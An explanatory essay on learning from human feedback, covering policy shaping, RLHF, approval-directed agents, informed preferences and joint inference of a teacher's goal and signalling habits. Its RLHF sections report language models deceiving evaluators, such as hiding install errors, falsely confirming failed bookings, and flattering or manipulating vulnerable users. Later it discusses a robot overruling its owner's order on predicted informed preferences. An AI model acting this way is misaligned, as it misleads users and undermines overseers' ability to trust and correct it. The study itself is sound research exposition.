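In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that human feedback works best when the learner treats it as information about how valuable an action is, rather than as a reward. They imagine a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work. A learner that wrote clearly for the praise would now stop, as an animal stops visiting a tree that no longer bears fruit. Allen continues because he took the praise to mean that clear sentences were good.

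People seem to expect something similar of punishment. In experiments reported in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference*, they expected a harmless punishment that got its message across to work as well as one that hurt. In the 2019 paper, Ho and his co-authors also checked whether mixing shocks and praise on one scale had confused people. They gave 40 people a scale of purely physical responses, from shocks to biscuits, and another 40 a purely verbal scale. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group gave feedback containing at least one profitable cycle, so people apparently use even physical rewards such as biscuits to communicate.

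*Policy shaping*, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) introduced, turns this reading into an algorithm. It treats each "good" or "bad" as a label on the action the learner chose in that situation. Let *C* be the teacher's reliability, the probability that a label is right. If an action is good, a particular set of *p* positive and *n* negative labels has probability *C*<sup>p</sup>(1−*C*)<sup>n</sup>. If the action is bad, the same labels have probability (1−*C*)<sup>p</sup>*C*<sup>n</sup>. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

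$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = p - n.$$

The probability that a move is good depends on the labels only through Δ, the number of "good" labels minus the number of "bad" ones. If a teacher who is right 70% of the time (*C* = 0.7) has labelled a move "good" three times and "bad" once, Δ is 2 and the probability that the move is good is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. With *C* = 0.5, the labels are as random as coin flips, and the probability stays at 50% however many there are.

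After ten trips round the garden, a reward-maximising dog has earned 10 points and wants to go again. A policy-shaping dog has collected ten "bad" labels for the step from the path into the garden, so Δ is −10 and the probability that this step is good is about 0.02%. Praise for the other steps can't offset this, because the dog never adds up labels from different steps. For the same reason, a policy-shaping robot has no motive to drive away a harsh teacher, since it treats the criticism as plentiful information about what not to do.

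Cederborg and colleagues tested the method on Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets and avoids a ghost. They had 26 volunteers watch recorded games and press one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. A standard reinforcement learner then played 1,000 games. It multiplied the probability it would otherwise have given each move by the probability that the move was good, estimated from the labels with *C* set at 0.7, and rescaled the results to sum to one.

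The learner averaged 426 points on one board and 354 on another without any labels, 444 and 372 with a simulated teacher's labels, and 462 and 413 with the volunteers' labels. Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to do worse than the simulated teacher, which knew a strategy that always won. But the simulated teacher marked a move as bad whenever its own strategy would have done something else, even if the move was another way to win, while the human teachers could recognise several good ways to play.

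Pac-Man keeps score, though, so this learner had a reward signal throughout, and the labels only sped up its learning. The result shows that amateurs' labels are useful when treated as judgments of actions, but not that a learner could learn from them alone. The formula also treats each label as independent evidence, but someone who misjudges a move once will probably misjudge it again. The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time, so the learner also needs a way to interpret missing labels, which a later section discusses.

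Policy shaping doesn't describe all of the dog trainers either, because the 17 who praised steps along the path in the wrong direction were not labelling correct actions. They may have been teaching the dog to stay on the path first, and planning to teach it to go to the house later.

The method also doesn't stop a robot from sweeping dust under the rug. An owner who sees a spotless floor and says "good" has labelled the sweeping as a good action, so the robot will repeat it with more confidence. The robot has no reason to hide dust to earn praise, but it will hide dust if it comes to believe that doing so is right.

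### Language models trained on approval

After a language model has learned to imitate text, developers commonly train it on people's judgements. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers with high predicted ratings. This last step assumes that answers that earn more praise are more successful.

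Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the people doing the rating see only part of what the system did. For any run of the system, we can write

$$\text{believed value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate},$$

where the last two terms measure how far the evaluators err in either direction. Training on ratings pushes up the believed value. Suppose it produces a policy whose true value is lower than that of the best available policy, but which the evaluators rate at least as highly. Then the evaluators must, on average, overestimate it more than they would the best policy, or underestimate it less.

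Lang and colleagues call the first result deceptive inflation. One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and suppresses the error messages, so that a failed installation looks successful. They call the other result overjustification, in which the system gives up some real performance to make a good impression. A cleaning robot would do this if it kept stopping work to show its owner the corners it had finished. Both results can occur even when the evaluators reason perfectly well from what they see, because the system gains by choosing what to show them.

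A model trained to maximise approval can learn to deceive its evaluators and to single out those who are easiest to manipulate. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, a model that helped with bookings learned to tell users that a booking had gone through when it had failed. In another, only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, and the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving acceptably with everyone else. A check of a few dozen conversations could easily have missed this. Because the users were themselves language models, the experiments show what this kind of training can produce but are weaker evidence of how often it happens with real people.

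In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The model had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

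We can't tell from this account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings alone. But we would expect flattery if users press thumbs-up partly because an answer was right and partly because it was pleasant to read.

### Asking for approval in advance

Every trick described so far works by earning praise later, after the learner has had a chance to affect what the teacher sees or thinks. A more careful design has the learner choose the action that the teacher would approve of *now*, if asked about it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, called such systems *approval-directed agents*. If asked, the owner of the kitchen would reject a plan to spill flour and be thanked for sweeping it up, or a plan to put the scorched shirt at the bottom of the pile.

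*"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) defends this idea but rejects the training methods Christiano proposed for it. The essay bases its argument on a comparison by Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise the output of a utility function stored in its own memory can do so by editing the function to give a high number. The usual remedy is to have the agent judge its plans with its current function, which gives a low score to the plan of editing it. Similarly, an agent that tries to maximise a person's evaluation can do well by deceiving or brainwashing the person. If the person as they are now judges the plans, brainwashing gets a low score too.

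The essay argues that imagined approval already restrains people. In its example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he might be quite sure he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. But when he considers the trick, he imagines what Hugh would think of it, and the plan becomes unattractive before he has done anything. If some people sometimes act this way even when nobody will find out, then a capable mind can be built so that imagined approval restrains it too.

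Demski raised two difficulties, which the essay accepts. The first is that a real person can't inspect the agent's plans. Someone on an ordinary day considers several plans a second, or millions in a year, and a machine's plans may be written in concepts that nobody else can read. The agent therefore needs a learned stand-in for the teacher, which may differ from the real one. The second is that the judge limits the agent. If the agent's best idea involves physics that the teacher has never heard of, today's teacher has no opinion on it. The essay doesn't claim to solve either problem, and a commenter added that nothing corrects an imagined judge who has drifted from what is actually good.

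Approval in advance seems to defeat strategies that depend on manipulating the teacher, but it helps less when the teacher is merely ignorant. The owner of the flat may well say yes to "shall I make the floor spotless in two minutes?" without realising that the dust would be swept under the rug. To answer correctly, the stand-in for the owner would have to judge as the owner would if they knew about the dust, rather than predict what the owner would say.

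### When the carer leaves

A small experiment in *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) shows both what a learned stand-in can do and how it can go wrong. A learner moves around a grid of 25 squares with a few obstacles. It loses 0.045 points for each step forward, and a carer praises it with 0.4 points when it reaches a green square. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon becomes good at finding the green square. After 6,000 rounds the carer leaves. The learner now loses points by moving and gains none, so it unlearns the task and its performance drops to zero.

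Their proposed learner trains a second network to predict the carer's rewards while the carer is still there. Once the carer has gone, it rewards itself with the predictions:

$$U = R_e + P\,R_s + (1-P)\,R_i.$$

*R*<sub>e</sub> is the reward from the surroundings, here only a penalty for walking. *R*<sub>s</sub> is the carer's reward, *R*<sub>i</sub> is the predicted reward, and *P* is 1 when the carer is present and 0 when absent. This learner kept reaching the green square as often as one whose carer had stayed. It could also learn new things alone. After training with one obstacle, it practised on grids with five, guided only by its own predictions, and did about as well as a learner that still received the carer's real rewards.

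This is one way to make Allen's behaviour precise. The learner no longer depends on continued praise, but it still treats the carer's rewards as the goal and will learn the carer's mistakes too. If the carer has only ever looked at the top of the rug, the learner will predict rewards based only on the top.

The predictions also have to be accurate. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the second network on a twelfth of the data, the learner's internal reward rose after the carer left, but it reached fewer green squares. Like the dog in the garden, it had found a loop that its own model of the carer rewarded, even though the loop didn't lead to the green square.

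## Defining success when nobody can measure it

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner could tell that their learner had gone wrong because they had placed the green square and could count how often the learner reached it. Nobody can count successes like this in the flat with the rug. If neither the owner's habits nor the owner's praise defines the robot's goal, we need another definition of doing what the owner wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer begin with an artificially simple world in which a number defines success.

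### The expected score of a policy

In this world the teacher has a utility function *u*\*, which already takes every future consequence of an action into account. A learner succeeds to the extent that its policy π has a high expected score:

$$\text{success} = E\big[u^*(s, \pi(s))\big].$$

Here *s* is a situation picked at random from those the learner might face, π(*s*) is the action the policy chooses there, and *E* is the average over situations, weighted by how common they are.

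Suppose the owner of the flat has guests on one evening in five. On those evenings, *u*\* is 8 for sweeping the dust under the rug and 2 for cleaning properly, because the guests would arrive halfway through. On other evenings, it is −5 for sweeping the dust under the rug and 10 for cleaning properly. A robot that always cleans properly has an expected score of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4. A robot that always sweeps the dust under the rug gets 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 5 = −2.4. The best policy is to sweep the dust under the rug when guests are coming and clean properly otherwise, which scores 9.6.

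Praise and demonstrations don't appear in the formula. They may help the robot guess the 8 and the −5, but a robot that guessed correctly without them would score just as well. The score also doesn't depend on how sensible the guess was. For any record of the teacher's behaviour, at least one policy is the best choice given that evidence, but a robot that adopts it will still do badly if its owner turns out to be unusual.

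### Seven steps to a real teacher

Real owners don't have a score in their heads for every action a robot could take. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore move from the simple world to a real one by removing one simplification at a time. Several of these simplifications concern the *signal model*, written Ω, which is the rule that determines how the teacher's goal and situation produce the behaviour the learner observes. One such rule is "press the button whenever the robot does better than last time".

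| Step | Simplification removed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | The learner knows Ω, sees the whole world and works out *u*\* from a fixed record |
| 2 | The learner knows Ω | It has to work out Ω and *u*\* together |
| 3 | The record is fixed | It can choose actions that produce useful evidence |
| 4 | The teacher sees everything | *u*\* can depend on the world and on the teacher's picture of it |
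| 5 | The learner sees everything | It has to rely on sensor readings |
| 6 | The learner knows how likely each Ω is | It starts from its own hypotheses about teachers |
| 7 | The teacher has a *u*\* | Informed preferences define success |

The simple worlds make some problems easier to study. If a robot in a noisy room hears "good" and then "bad" after doing the same thing twice, it may have misheard. In a world it observes perfectly, there must be another explanation, such as that the teacher missed part of the action, was rewarding improvement, or felt sorry for the robot.

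Step 4 covers both kinds of owner by letting *u*\* depend on the teacher's beliefs about the flat as well as on the flat itself. An owner can then want the dust gone, want to believe it is gone, or both, and the definition of success stays the same.

The definition of success stays the same in the first six worlds, where a researcher can write down a *u*\*, hide it from the learner and mark the learner's policy against it. In the seventh there is no *u*\* to write down, because the teacher is a person who has never thought about most of the things a robot might do. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that this makes no difference to the learner, which could never see *u*\* anyway. It does affect the people assessing the learner, who no longer have a *u*\* to mark its policy against.

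### What the teacher would want if they knew

Cederborg and Oudeyer replace *u*\* with the teacher's *informed preferences*. For a single decision, such as how the robot should clean the flat tonight, the set Σ contains only the things the owner doesn't know but would consider relevant if made aware of them. Suppose the robot has to drag furniture about to clean properly, and the noise annoys the neighbours. The owner was out and is delighted with the flat. If the owner would think worse of this way of cleaning after hearing about the noise, then the noise belongs in Σ.

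Σ can also include concepts the owner has never come across, strategies the owner has never thought of, and corrections to a misunderstanding that made the owner want something. The *informed version* of the owner is an imaginary person, the owner as they would be after learning everything in Σ. This person ranks the robot's available actions by how good they would be for the actual owner, who still knows none of it. The ranking is the owner's informed preferences, and the robot succeeds to the extent that it chooses actions near the top.

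What goes into Σ depends on the teacher, so the designer doesn't decide it. The dust under the rug is in Σ for an owner who wants a clean flat, but it may not be for one who just wants the flat to look presentable for guests. The existence of a method that uses less electricity may be in Σ for a thrifty owner, but it might not be if that method had unacceptable side effects.

A ranking shows which action is better on a given evening but, unlike scores, not by how much, so nobody could use it to calculate the 9.6 in the earlier example. A robot that has to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely small benefit needs to know how much better or worse the outcomes are. It can still use a utility function for this, but only as its own model of the teacher.

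### Steve, Bill and the masked driver

Cederborg and Oudeyer use a story about a security robot to explain why the informed version should choose on behalf of the actual teacher, rather than say what they would want for themselves. Steve expects a man called Bill to break into his building, and he has bought the robot to take revenge by showing the police a video of the crime. The robot has pictures of Bill. It also knows that it is expensive and that a burglar who saw it might take it.

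One night a truck drives through a door. A masked driver, clearly much taller than Bill, gets out and starts loading things into the truck. The robot hides, triggers the alarm and sends Steve a video feed. Steve, at home, orders the robot to get a picture of Bill's face. When he sees that it is hiding, he gives it a huge negative score and tells it to move forward.

If the robot obeys, Steve will probably lose an expensive robot in exchange for pictures of someone he has no interest in. He would presumably consider this relevant, so it belongs in Σ. If nothing else belongs in Σ, and Steve, knowing this, would think it best for himself that the robot stay hidden, then hiding is the right action, despite the order and the score.

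Now suppose that the building keeps no routine recordings, so Steve may never find out that the burglar wasn't Bill unless the robot moves. Say the robot is worth 10 to him and knowing the truth is worth 15. If the robot moves forward, the actual Steve gains 15 and loses 10, so it should move. An informed Steve, who already knows that the burglar isn't Bill, would gain nothing and lose 10, so for himself he would want the robot to stay hidden. A robot that did what an informed Steve would want for himself would therefore stay hidden and leave the actual Steve blaming Bill.

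Cederborg and Oudeyer admit that many unknown facts could change the answer. The driver could be Bill's accomplice. Or the robot might roll forward and crush a butterfly that would otherwise distract Steve while he was driving the next day and cause a fatal crash. In that case the robot ought to move, but it has no way to know this. They reply that the butterfly poses the same problem for any robot whose definition of success counts Steve's death as bad. A robot can only make its best guess from the information it has.

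This seems right about the butterfly, but another of their possibilities is a harder case. If Steve understood enough cognitive science to see why he wants revenge, he might decide not to seek it. That knowledge would change his aim, whereas the facts about the driver only affect how he can achieve it. Philosophers argued about cases like this for decades before anyone applied the idea to robots.

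### The traveller who wanted milk

An *ideal-adviser theory* defines what is good for a person as what a better-informed version of that person would want for them. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with an ordinary person, A, and imagines A+, a version of A who has complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning about how to achieve his ends. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were in A's position.

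Railton's example is Lonnie, who is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse. Lonnie-Plus does know, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton asks A+ about A for much the same reason that the robot needs an informed Steve's opinion about the actual Steve. A+ already has all the information, so he doesn't want more for himself, but A may badly need some.

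Railton gives A+ full information, while Cederborg and Oudeyer include only what the teacher would consider relevant to a particular choice. Railton also thinks that facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus's wishes only reflect those facts. In Cederborg and Oudeyer's definition, by contrast, the informed teacher's opinion determines what counts as success.

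This exposes their definition to an objection by the philosopher David Enoch, which *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) tries to answer. We put a new battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate. Similarly, if what is good for people depends on what they want, there seems to be no reason to improve their information before asking them. Sobel answers that people need an accurate idea of an option in order to want or reject *that option*. In a careful test of which ice cream you like best, you would cleanse your palate between flavours so that other tastes didn't affect your response. Similarly, the owner who admires the spotless floor is responding to a mistaken idea of the flat rather than to its actual condition.

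Sobel also notes that theories of well-being usually leave out some informed desires, because people sometimes knowingly sacrifice their own good. An owner might want the robot to carry a neighbour's shopping every week, even if the owner gets nothing from it. To include such desires, we have to read "best for the teacher" more broadly than "in the teacher's interest".

### How information changes the adviser

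Giving someone a great deal of information may turn them into someone else. Connie Rosati, another philosopher, made this objection in a 1995 article reviewed by Norlin (1995). A woman might freely point out her friends' faults without sensing how uncomfortable this makes them. To fully understand the situation, an adviser would have to feel the friends' discomfort, which requires a capacity for empathy that the woman lacks. She may therefore have no reason to care what such a person wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to order chocolate pie.

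Railton's two-person structure helps here, because an adviser who loves chocolate can know that the actual woman hates it and recommend something else. But Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, asks what standard the adviser should use to make this adjustment. John may want his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, but that doesn't make cleaning it good for the neighbour. An adviser could also have selfish or even cruel wishes for his less informed self. We could require him to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for the other person, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

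Cederborg and Oudeyer partly avoid this problem by asking for the informed teacher's opinion of what would be best, rather than a wish. John could admit that his neighbour would be better off leaving the path alone. They don't define "best", but this gap is less serious in a definition of a robot's task than it would be in a theory of what is good for people, because the robot only has to predict an opinion, and people form opinions about what is good for them without a theory.

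Shemmer also argues that an adviser can justify some advice much more easily than other advice. If I'm about to drink a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, my adviser can appeal to my existing wish to stay alive. But suppose I have only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and my adviser has tried vanilla and loved it. Shemmer thinks the adviser's delight doesn't justify his wanting me to want vanilla unless it serves something I already want. He concludes that the theory leaves out things we ordinarily consider good for us.

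The distinction is useful for a robot, even if many people will feel that the adviser can reasonably recommend vanilla. Telling the owner about the dust, or telling Steve that the burglar isn't Bill, is like telling someone about the petrol, because it connects a missing fact with something the person already wants. A robot that expects Steve to give up revenge after a course in cognitive science is speculating far more.

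A separate objection is that nobody could be fully informed. To compare two lives, an adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. According to Shemmer, both Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Rosati argued that this would require the adviser to hold conflicting points of view at once. Rosati's example, as Norlin describes it, is a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Unlike choosing a flavour of ice cream, choosing one of these lives means developing or suppressing certain sensibilities. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

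Shemmer thinks this argument succeeds against the theory in its usual form. Norlin doubts that Rosati has shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also points out that the argument works only against theories that require *full* information. It would not apply to a theory based on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing.

Σ is also limited, though in a different way. To judge how the robot cleaned the flat, the owner has to know about the dust and perhaps the neighbours, but not what it is like to be a monk. The objection therefore has little force against a cleaning robot. It has more force against a software assistant that helps someone decide whether to have children, because that person would probably consider it relevant what each life is like from the inside. Cederborg and Oudeyer don't restrict Σ to what the teacher can understand, so for large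 decisions it could become as demanding as Railton's full information.

Even if an idealised adviser is possible, they may not give a single answer. *On the limits of idealized values* raises this problem of indeterminacy for the view that what you should value depends on what an idealised version of you would value. For example, Steve might forgive Bill if he learned about prisons first and Bill's earlier crimes second, but not if he learned about them in the opposite order. Railton suggests that we can often say how a small change in someone's beliefs would change their desires, and that we could build up to A+, the idealised version of that person, through many small changes. He concedes that this works only if the order doesn't matter, which he calls "a big 'if'". He is less worried about ties, since several options can be equally good for a person.

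Indeterminacy matters for a robot only when it affects what the robot should do. Every version of Steve, forgiving or not, would presumably want the robot to stay away from a burglar who isn't Bill and might steal the robot, as long as Steve could later find out who the burglar was. If the informed versions of Steve disagreed about what the robot should do, the definition would not determine an action, and the designer would have to add a rule, such as doing nothing drastic.

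### A messy standard or a tidy one

Cederborg and Oudeyer call their own criterion messy and accept that it provides no number guaranteed to represent success. They argue that this is unavoidable because the world is too complicated for any tidy criterion to be accurate. Anyone who adopts a tidy criterion therefore has to decide when it is suitable, and no formula can settle that. Their example is a robot designed to minimise dust that burns down the building. It scores perfectly but has obviously failed. Other mismatches between score and success are harder to spot, and maximising the score does not require a robot to look for them.

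An engineer might object that a standard nobody can measure is no help in building anything. If two companies each claimed that their robot better served its owners' informed preferences, it is unclear how anyone would settle the matter. Sobel acknowledges that critics often complain that we can't know much about what a highly idealised person would want. Telling the owner everything and then asking would not fully solve the problem because, as Railton admits, the information may change the desires we were trying to find out about. He points out, though, that asking people about their ordinary preferences can also change them.

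The definition is also open to abuse. Steve's robot ignores a direct order because it predicts that Steve would agree if he knew more. A badly designed robot, or its manufacturer, could defend almost any disobedience this way. The definition identifies the right action but doesn't specify how confident a robot should be before it overrules its owner.

These objections show that informed preferences can't replace a test score, but such preferences can still guide a designer. Cederborg and Oudeyer point out that success is easier to observe in some tasks than in others, so researchers can choose experiments where they expect to see it clearly. They can write a *u*\* for a simulated teacher, as in the first six steps, and check whether the learner finds it. With real people, they can often check one missing fact at a time, for example by lifting the rug and watching the owner's face. If the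 owner is horrified, the robot has probably failed, even if the owner had praised it often.

The criterion also affects what the robot should do. Unlike a praise maximiser, a robot that is unsure of its owner's informed preferences has a reason to sweep dust under the rug while the owner is watching, as a later section explains.

Cederborg and Oudeyer observe that we can treat the robot's built-in assumptions about people, together with its rules for revising them, as a starting set of probabilities over what the teacher might want and how the teacher might show it. Choosing the best policy is then a well-defined problem again, at least in principle, but the solution is only the best policy given those assumptions. If the designers never allowed for an owner who just wants the flat to look presentable, the robot could follow that policy perfectly and still be scrubbing the floor when the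 guests arrive.

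## Inferring the goal and the meaning of the signals together

Suppose the designers allow for both an owner who wants the flat clean and one who just wants it to look presentable. The robot still has to work out which owner it has, and the praise it hears is hard to interpret, because some owners say "good robot" when the robot has done well and others say it out of kindness. If the robot knew either what its owner wanted or what the praise meant, it could soon work out the other, but it starts out knowing neither.

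Grizou, in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, compares this to learning chess from someone who speaks French when you know neither the game nor the language. Engineers usually avoid the problem by settling one of the unknowns in advance. They give people a fixed list of commands, or hold a calibration session in which they choose the task and so know what each signal must mean. But a learner can also infer both unknowns together. With two goals and two kinds of owner, the calculation is short.

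### When the learner knows how the teacher signals

In the first of Cederborg and Oudeyer's simplified worlds, the learner knows the signal model Ω and only has to find the teacher's utility function. The state of the world, *s*, and the learner's action, *a*, together make up the *situation*, Ξ. The teacher responds with a *teaching signal*, *f*, which may be a word, a glance, a button press or nothing. The *history*, *h*, is the record of all earlier situations and signals.

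Ω takes the situation, the history and a utility function, and gives a probability to each signal the teacher might send. The history matters because some teachers respond to more than the latest action. One of Cederborg and Oudeyer's examples is a teacher who scores each action by how much better it was than the average of the previous six. Another teacher demonstrates the task perfectly 80% of the time and otherwise acts at random. The learner can still infer the goal from a teacher this random, though more slowly, because each possible goal still gives the observed signal a definite probability.

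Let *u* be a candidate for the teacher's utility function. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(u \mid f) = \frac{P(u)\,P(f \mid u, \Omega, \Xi, h)}{\sum_{u'} P(u')\,P(f \mid u', \Omega, \Xi, h)}.$$

A candidate becomes more likely if it predicted the signal better than the candidates did on average.

Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to have either of two goals, "clean" and "looks clean". It knows that the owner *praises good results*, which means praising 90% of the results they want and 10% of those they don't. The robot sweeps dust under the rug in full view of the owner, who says nothing. An owner who wants a clean flat would stay silent with probability 0.9, and one who only wants it to look clean would do so with probability 0.1, so the probability of "clean" rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

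Now suppose the robot knows instead that its owner *always encourages*, and praises whatever it does 70% of the time. Silence has a probability of 0.3 under either goal, so the odds stay even and the robot learns nothing about the rug.

### When it has to learn both

In the second world, the learner doesn't know Ω either. It has a list of candidates for Ω as well as for *u*, and it considers them in pairs:

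$$P(u, \Omega \mid f) \propto P(u)\,P(\Omega)\,P(f \mid u, \Omega, \Xi, h).$$

The sign ∝ means that the learner calculates the right-hand side for every pair and then rescales the results to add up to one. To find the probability of a particular goal or signal model, it adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

The robot's two signal models also start with even odds, so each of the four pairs of goal and signal model starts at 0.25. The robot sweeps the dust under the rug and hears nothing. Next time, it puts the dust in the bin and the owner praises it. Binning the dust leaves a floor that is clean and looks clean, so it is good under either goal.

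| Goal and signal model | Probability of silence (rug) | After the silence | Probability of praise (bin) | After the praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, praises good results | 0.9 | 0.563 | 0.9 | 0.614 |
| Looks clean, praises good results | 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.9 | 0.068 |
| Clean, always encourages | 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.7 | 0.159 |
| Looks clean, always encourages | 0.3 | 0.188 | 0.7 | 0.159 |

After the silence, the probability of "clean" is 0.563 + 0.188, or about 0.75. The silence is also evidence about how the owner uses praise. An owner who always encourages would probably have said something, so the probability of "praises good results" rises to about 0.63.

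Tuesday's praise raises the probability of "clean" again, to about 0.77. It does so indirectly, since praise for binning the dust was equally likely under either goal. The praise makes it more likely (about 0.68) that this owner praises good results, and if so, Monday's silence over the rug was a complaint, which supports "clean".

This works only if the robot keeps the probabilities of all four pairs. If it kept only the two totals, 0.75 for "clean" and 0.63 for "praises good results", and multiplied them to rebuild the pairs, it would be treating the goal and the meaning of the praise as independent, and the praise would leave the probability of "clean" at 0.75.

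Cederborg and Oudeyer's formula for the pairs is correct, but their two printed equations for the totals multiply by the starting probability twice, once inside the sum and once in front of it. The error cancels out on the first update when the starting odds are even, as they are here, but with uneven odds it can move the probability in the wrong direction. For example, if the robot began by giving "clean" a probability of 0.2, the owner's silence should raise that to 0.43, because silence is three times as likely under "clean" as under "looks clean". The printed equation lowers it to 0.16.

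### When there are too many pairs

With twenty goals and thirty signal models, the learner has 600 pairs to track, which is easy for a computer. But signal models usually contain quantities that can take any value, such as how often the teacher makes mistakes or how many past attempts they compare the latest one with. The sums then become integrals over many dimensions, and Cederborg and Oudeyer expect that nobody will be able to calculate them exactly.

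The first method is a deliberately crude substitute. After every interaction, the learner gives a point to the signal model whose prediction came closest to what the teacher did. It then uses the model with the most points to interpret the next signal. Even this should do better than a fixed interpretation, because a learner that started with the wrong idea of its teacher can drop it.

Their more serious proposals borrow from *expectation-maximisation* (EM), a standard statistical method for problems with two linked unknowns. For example, a scatter of points might come from two overlapping clouds. If you knew which cloud each point came from, you could easily find the clouds' centres, and if you knew the centres, you could make a good guess at which cloud each point came from. EM starts with a rough guess at both, then improves each in turn while holding the other fixed.

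The learner has to infer both the goal and the signal model, and it keeps a modest number of candidates for each. When a new signal arrives, it discards candidates that predicted the signal badly and replaces them with new ones, spread out so that they don't all end up in the same place. It then adjusts the surviving signal models using its current beliefs about the goal, adjusts the goals using the signal models, and repeats both adjustments until little changes. Robots face a similar problem when they have to map a building while working out where they are in it.

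Alternating like this can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the robot, having raised the probability of "praises good results" to 0.68, goes back to the first evening and interprets the silence again, using 0.68 instead of the original one half. It would conclude that "clean" has a probability of 0.81, although the exact answer is 0.77, because the silence had already helped raise the figure to 0.68. A learner that reinterprets its old evidence this way many times could become very sure of a goal from one quiet evening.

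### A teacher with several habits

The two owners in the example each have a single way of responding. A real owner might praise good results most of the time, encourage the robot when it seems to be struggling, and shout when it breaks a vase. Cederborg and Oudeyer therefore build Ω out of several *signal generators*, each of which is one habit of the teacher's. A generator has a rule for producing signals and a *generating tendency*, *G*, which is higher in situations that tend to set the habit off. The probability that generator *n* produces the next signal is its share of the total tendency:

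$$P(\text{generator } n) = \frac{G_n}{\sum_m G_m}.$$

One proposal describes six ways a teacher might produce signals while helping a robot play basketball and do similar tasks. For example, the teacher may demonstrate again after a failed attempt, comment on the robot's progress, or press a reward button based on some mixture of absolute and relative performance. The teacher may also look at the object the robot handled badly, or give the largest possible punishment, with a surprised and angry face, because something has broken. If the ball goes through a window, a robot that recognises this last habit can tell that the punishment is for the window, not for how far the ball landed from the hoop.

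The sixth habit is pressing the reward button to cheer up a robot that has failed a lot and looks sad. Cederborg and Oudeyer consider such signals actively harmful to a learner trying to find out what the teacher wants, which is why the learner should model them. Suppose that when the robot looks sad, its owner responds with encouragement 60% of the time and with an honest verdict 40% of the time. Encouragement is always praise, while an honest verdict is praise for 90% of good actions and 10% of bad ones. The robot assigns a 50% probability to its last action being good, and then receives praise. There is a 75% chance that the praise was encouragement, so the probability that the action was good rises only to 60%. If the robot had taken the praise for an honest verdict, that probability would have risen to 90%.

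The learner doesn't know in advance which habit produced which signal, so it has to estimate this too. It assigns each past signal to the habits likely to have produced it, then updates its beliefs about the goal, the rule each habit follows, and the situations that trigger each habit. It repeats these steps using the updated beliefs.

One of their examples shows why a robot should reinterpret old signals. The robot throws a basketball, just misses, and hears "good robot". It may suppose that the teacher wants the ball near the hoop and is rewarding an improvement. Later it works out that the teacher only cares whether the ball goes in. Since the throw missed, the comment can't have been about the result, so the teacher was probably praising a throw that was close to a successful one. The robot can now interpret every similar comment that way, including those it heard weeks ago.

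All this depends on having the right kinds of generator on the list and enough data to fit them. Cederborg and Oudeyer don't test the algorithm on people. They present it to show that the problem now has a form that standard methods can handle, and they say the success of those methods will depend on ordinary factors such as the number of unknowns and the quality of the data.

### Using one source to decode another

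The hard part of this kind of inference is getting started, which is easier if the learner already understands at least one source of information reasonably well. Suppose a teacher often fails at their own demonstrations, like the basketball player earlier. If the task is simple and there are many demonstrations, a robot may be able to work out the goal despite the failures. It can then tell which demonstrations failed, and learn how this particular teacher's face and posture look after a failure. On a harder task, where most attempts fail and demonstrations are scarce, it can use the teacher's reactions to pick out the few attempts worth learning from.

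The robot's failure detector doesn't have to be very accurate. Without one, the robot would weight misses and hits equally, so even a detector that is right somewhat more often than chance helps.

A learner could discover in much the same way that praise is sometimes only encouragement. It has to fail at a task whose goal it already knows and notice that it sometimes gets praise anyway. If that praise tends to come in a particular tone of voice, the learner can check for the same pattern in an unrelated task. It can then give praise in that tone less weight when it doesn't know a task's goal. Human learners do this when they hear "never mind, good try".

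Tasks a robot has already learned can also help a designer choose sensors. Suppose one program for reading faces misses anger and boredom, and another misses disappointment and fear. They may be equally accurate overall, but the one that detects disappointment may be much more useful for recognizing the robot's mistakes. The robot can compare the programs by checking which one's output would have helped it learn the tasks it already knows.

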